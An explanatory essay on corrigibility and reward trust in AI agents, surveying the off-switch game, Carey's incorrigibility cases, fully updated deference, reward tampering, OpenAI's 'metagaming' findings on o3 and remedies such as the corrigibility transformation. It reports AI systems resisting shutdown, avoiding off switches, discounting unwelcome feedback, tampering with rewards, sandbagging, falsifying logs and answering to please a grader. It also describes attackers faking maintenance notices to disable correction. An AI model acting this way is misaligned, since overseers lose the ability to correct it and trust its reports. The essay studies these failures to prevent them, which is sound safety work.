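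*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and uses the orders to infer what the human wants. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of the human eventually does better than one that always obeys. The robot's eventual advantage can be larger when the human makes more mistakes, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

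These gains can turn into losses if the model is wrong. The robot described earlier assumes that reward changes in a straight line with speed, so medium speed can never look best to it. If its owner orders medium speed, perhaps because of the noise, the robot concludes that the owner has made a mistake and disobeys.

In simulations, robots whose models left out things the human cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included things the human didn't care about obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do well. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a more complex model.

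They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) without question. For each order, it estimates what the human wants from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to the same action. A robot that uses the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the goal that makes the order most probable, should almost always pass if its model is adequate. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others.

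The test does not catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one because its software treats both as the same action. When the human repeatedly orders the good action, the robot predicts each order perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action forever. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every shutdown order and still pass its own test.

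Carey's other cases involve a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, both equally likely, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The sign error makes the robot value the risky action at either 2 or 54. It prefers that action in both cases, so nothing it learns from the human can change its choice. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown button.

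| Change to the robot | What happens |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | The faulty robot ignores it |
| The software forces the robot to obey | The human can stop a faulty robot, and the average result is 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | The faulty robot avoids it |
| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Even a sound robot shuts down, so the average result is 0 |
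| Shutting down earns what the robot would have expected from continuing | This works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if it brings a small gain |

The theorems about the off-switch game assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's goal are correct, so they don't cover these robots. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when that assumption has failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify thoroughly, keeps working even when the rest of the software has serious errors, and gives the robot no reason to remove it.

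### Fully updated deference

A robot in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that this reason disappears once the robot has learned everything it can from people. He calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely to be the right one, and people know which one is right. If the AI guesses and pursues one goal, it achieves 100 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, an average of about 33. If people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, they achieve 60. The AI can achieve nearly 100 by continuing to run, watching people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal itself. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

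Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that resisting would be harmless in this example. If the right goal is among the three and the AI identifies it correctly, people are better off when the AI keeps running. Resisting is dangerous when the right goal is not among the three, because the AI will then become confident in whichever wrong goal best fits what people do, and no further evidence can lead it to the right one.

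Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks it is serving human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It might take advice about the colour, but if every goal it considers possible involves paperclips, it will not treat any objection to the paperclips as evidence against making them.

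Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky's argument is a good one against the hope that, if an AI is uncertain about its goals, developers won't need a method of learning human values that eventually gives the right answer. But he doesn't think it rules out the approach in practice, because an AI might learn a narrower lesson, such as how to remain correctable, well enough that the problem never becomes serious. He also finds it mostly plausible that better models of human behaviour could keep pace with AI for a while. He still doubts that uncertainty about rewards addresses the main difficulties.

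Both sides agree that the range of goals the AI considers possible is critical. They disagree about whether developers can make that range wide enough, or at least rely on an imperfect one for a limited time. An agent that doubts its reward channel faces the same problem with the range of faults it considers. If a robot considers only that its channel is working correctly or is permanently inverted, it will never discover that the channel is inverted only at night.

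### Discounting unwelcome rewards

An agent that decides how much to trust each reward has some control over what it will learn. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes agents as selecting their future values when they update their current ones from incoming information. An agent that already prefers some values may also prefer the evidence that supports them.

Suppose 60 of 100 customers give the robot a 1 and 40 give it a 0, all accurately. If the robot dismisses half of the zeros as faulty, its apparent success rate rises from 60% to 75% (60/80), even though it hasn't altered any scores.

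Everitt and Hutter define *reward tampering* as behaviour that changes the objective to match reality, instead of changing reality to match the objective. An agent might rewrite the program that calculates its reward, influence the people who give feedback, or hold a picture in front of its camera. Biased discounting of rewards can have the same effect on learning, since dropping a reward is equivalent to changing it to the average. Unlike tampering, discounting leaves the recorded reward and its source intact, so somebody who checked only the recorded rewards would find nothing wrong. The log therefore has to include the weight given to each reward.

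A difference in how often an agent rejects good and bad reports doesn't prove bias. The same rule led the robot at the door to raise its estimate of inversion to 68% after "bad", and would have led it to lower the estimate to 0.6% after "good". Developers can instead check whether the agent's estimates are accurate. Among reports it considers 68% likely to be false, about 68% should turn out to be false, whether they were good news or bad. If only 20% of the bad news in that group is false, the agent is either rejecting bad news because it is unwelcome or using a bad model of its channel, and its weights need correcting in both cases.

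If developers train the agent's weights to increase the weighted average of its rewards, the best strategy is to give the highest rewards all the weight and the rest none, so the training itself would create a bias toward high rewards. Developers should instead train the weights to predict independently checked results.

### Distrust that confirms itself

An agent that distrusts a channel may stop using it, and then it can't find out that the channel works.

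Suppose an action is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, doing nothing is worth 0, and the robot thinks the action is 60% likely to be good. Acting without advice is worth 0.2 on average. The robot can ask a channel that is either always right or completely random, but asking costs 0.1. If s is the probability that the channel is always right, asking and following the advice is worth

0.6s + 0.1(1 − s) − 0.1 = 0.5s

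This is more than 0.2 only if s is above 0.4. A robot whose trust falls to 30% after an unlucky run of reports therefore stops asking, and its trust stays at 30% even if somebody repairs the channel the next day.

The decision is reasonable if the robot will face it only once. If it will make a thousand similar decisions, it should count the value of learning whether the channel works, and a few more questions would be well worth 0.1 each. Judging each question only by the decision at hand is the same mistake that makes a bandit algorithm drop its best action after a few bad results.

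Some agents also have a reason to avoid feedback they could believe. Everitt and Hutter describe agents that judge plans by their current goal and foresee that feedback will change it. If an expert and a fool both chase such an agent, it runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it adopts that person's goal and runs only from the other. If the fool catches it first, it therefore runs from the expert, the only person able to correct it.

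An agent that ignores the possibility that its goal will change has no reason to run away to prevent the change, but it also has no reason to protect its source of feedback. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that starts a diamond-making process nobody can stop. The agent can predict that its user will want no more after a million diamonds, but it goes ahead because its current goal rewards every diamond. The user can still change the agent's goal afterwards, but that won't stop the process.

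### Outsiders who provoke distrust

An outsider can use an agent's distrust against it without falsifying any rewards. Suppose somebody sends the robot a fake maintenance notice, which raises its estimate of the risk of inversion before the "bad" report arrives.

| Estimated risk that the channel is inverted | Belief in the action after a "bad" report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 89% |
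| 50% | 95% |

At 50%, the report has no effect, so the outsider has disabled the correction. An audit of the rewards would find that all of them were true.

A few conspicuous errors could do similar damage by leading an agent to reject a whole source. If a source supplies 1,000 scores and an attacker visibly spoils 20, the agent would also lose 980 sound scores. The robust algorithms described earlier limit the effect of the 20 false rewards, but that limit doesn't account for the sound scores the agent discards. Rejecting individual scores, and checking a random sample before rejecting a source, would reduce this loss.

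The agent must still heed genuine warnings. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent can accept its user's corrections while resisting everyone else's only if it can tell which changes come from the user. A warning that a reward channel has failed therefore needs at least as much authentication as the rewards it could invalidate.

### Language models that reason about their graders

Language models usually can't inspect their own rewards during training, but they can reason about what a grader probably rewards. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its models did this more often as reinforcement learning progressed. It calls this *metagaming*, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given.

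The main evidence comes from o3's training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about rewards and oversight in general, even on some tests where the total amount it reasoned hardly changed. OpenAI saw similar increases in newer models.

Later training had mixed effects. The table compares a late stage of o3's reinforcement learning with the released model.

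| Test | Reasoning about graders or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On a third test, with an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large improvement on the log test is encouraging, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or merely to stop writing about the grader. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with the coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

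A model may reason about its grader without wanting to please it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The paper measures this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

Two copies of a model are trained on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a style of Python code, while the developer's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions. If the first copy does so 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The leadership's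 opposing preference matters because a model that learned only that graders like list comprehensions might assume that users like them too.

The gap tended to grow from early to late in o3's reinforcement learning. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and the developer, against each other. The late model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

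To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders. The gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The measure therefore responds to a known difference, but because the unmodified model also showed a gap, comparing models or stages of training is probably safer than relying heavily on a single value.

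A reward-seeking model is almost the opposite of one that distrusts its rewards, since it follows the grader even when it has reason to think the grader is wrong. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Both kinds of model, however, need detailed knowledge of the grader, which reinforcement learning appears to be supplying. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that language models can be made to resist reinforcement.

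### Limiting the agent's discretion

An agent can help detect faults without being allowed to act on them. The simplest arrangement is for it to report a suspect reward but keep learning and behaving as if the reward were sound. The robot at the door would stop ringing the bell and tell its developers that the channel is 68% likely to be inverted, so that they could check it. They lose a few useful rings if the robot was right about the inversion, but avoid repeated harm if it was wrong.

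Rewarding an agent for every report of a faulty reward would encourage false alarms, and penalising every report would teach it to keep quiet. Developers could instead check a random sample of rewards and give the agent a penalty of (p − x)², where p is its stated probability of a fault and x is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't. Honest reports then have the lowest average penalty, provided that the checks are accurate. For example, if the true probability is 0.68, a report of 0.68 has an average penalty of about 0.22, compared with 0.68 for a report of 0 and 0.32 for a report of 1.

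A process outside the agent can set the weight given to each reward, as already happens in ordinary language-model training. Developers can inspect a fixed rule, test it on old data and apply it equally to praise and criticism. But if the rule automatically lowers a reward's weight whenever the agent complains, the agent controls the weights again. A complaint should lead to a check, and the result of the check should determine the weight.

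*Reversible trust* protects against distrust that confirms itself. The Monitor-Trust-Regulator method, for example, lowers a reward's weight but lets trust recover. Developers could also set a minimum weight, or have the agent consult a distrusted channel at random once in every 20 decisions. With a minimum weight of 0.1, 100 rewards from a repaired channel still count as much as ten at full weight. But false rewards from a channel that is still broken also keep some influence.

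*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes an agent's goal so that the agent has no reason to avoid correction. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to accept any update to its goal, including an order to shut down. It can refuse without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value its original goal would predict if it refused updates, whether or not it does refuse them, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, so it gains nothing from protecting its goal for later.

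Suppose a plan is worth 10, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, a human will stop the plan if they can, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Carry out the plan, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

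The original agent refuses to stop, while the transformed agent starts on the same plan but lets the human stop it. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives, as long as the agent's goal doesn't affect how the world responds and the original goal places no value on preventing updates for its own sake. The transformed agent still prefers to accept updates when the predicted value is wrong, because the same prediction appears in both options. A sign error like the one in Carey's example would therefore not make it refuse an order to shut down.

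Carey's case in which avoiding the button brings a small gain remains a problem. If the robot could reuse parts of the off switch, and unplugging it were worth 10.2 instead of 9, the transformed agent would unplug it. Hudson therefore advises developers to ensure that interfering with the update channel leaves the agent worse off.

Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent on its way to a goal could disable two kinds of tile that sent shutdown commands, but was supposed to disable only the unauthorised kind. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In the other, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update telling it to leave unripe fruit alone. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, although an agent that received a large reward for being updated also did well. No experiment has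 yet shown that the method works in a large language model.

| Remedy | What the agent still controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report without acting | Which rewards it flags | Somebody has to check the reports |
| Weights set by an outside process | Nothing, unless its reports affect the weights | The process can miss faults that the agent would notice |
| Reversible trust | How much it learns from each reward for now | A broken channel keeps some influence |
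| Corrigibility transformation | Its actions until an update arrives | The agent accepts bad updates as readily as good ones |

The first three remedies work well together because an outside process can use the agent's reports to choose what to check, and can restore a channel's weight once the channel passes the check. The transformation addresses a different danger, that the agent will resist correction, and it relies on the people who send the updates. If they act on a false reward and send a harmful update through the authorised channel, the agent receives the same bonus for accepting it.
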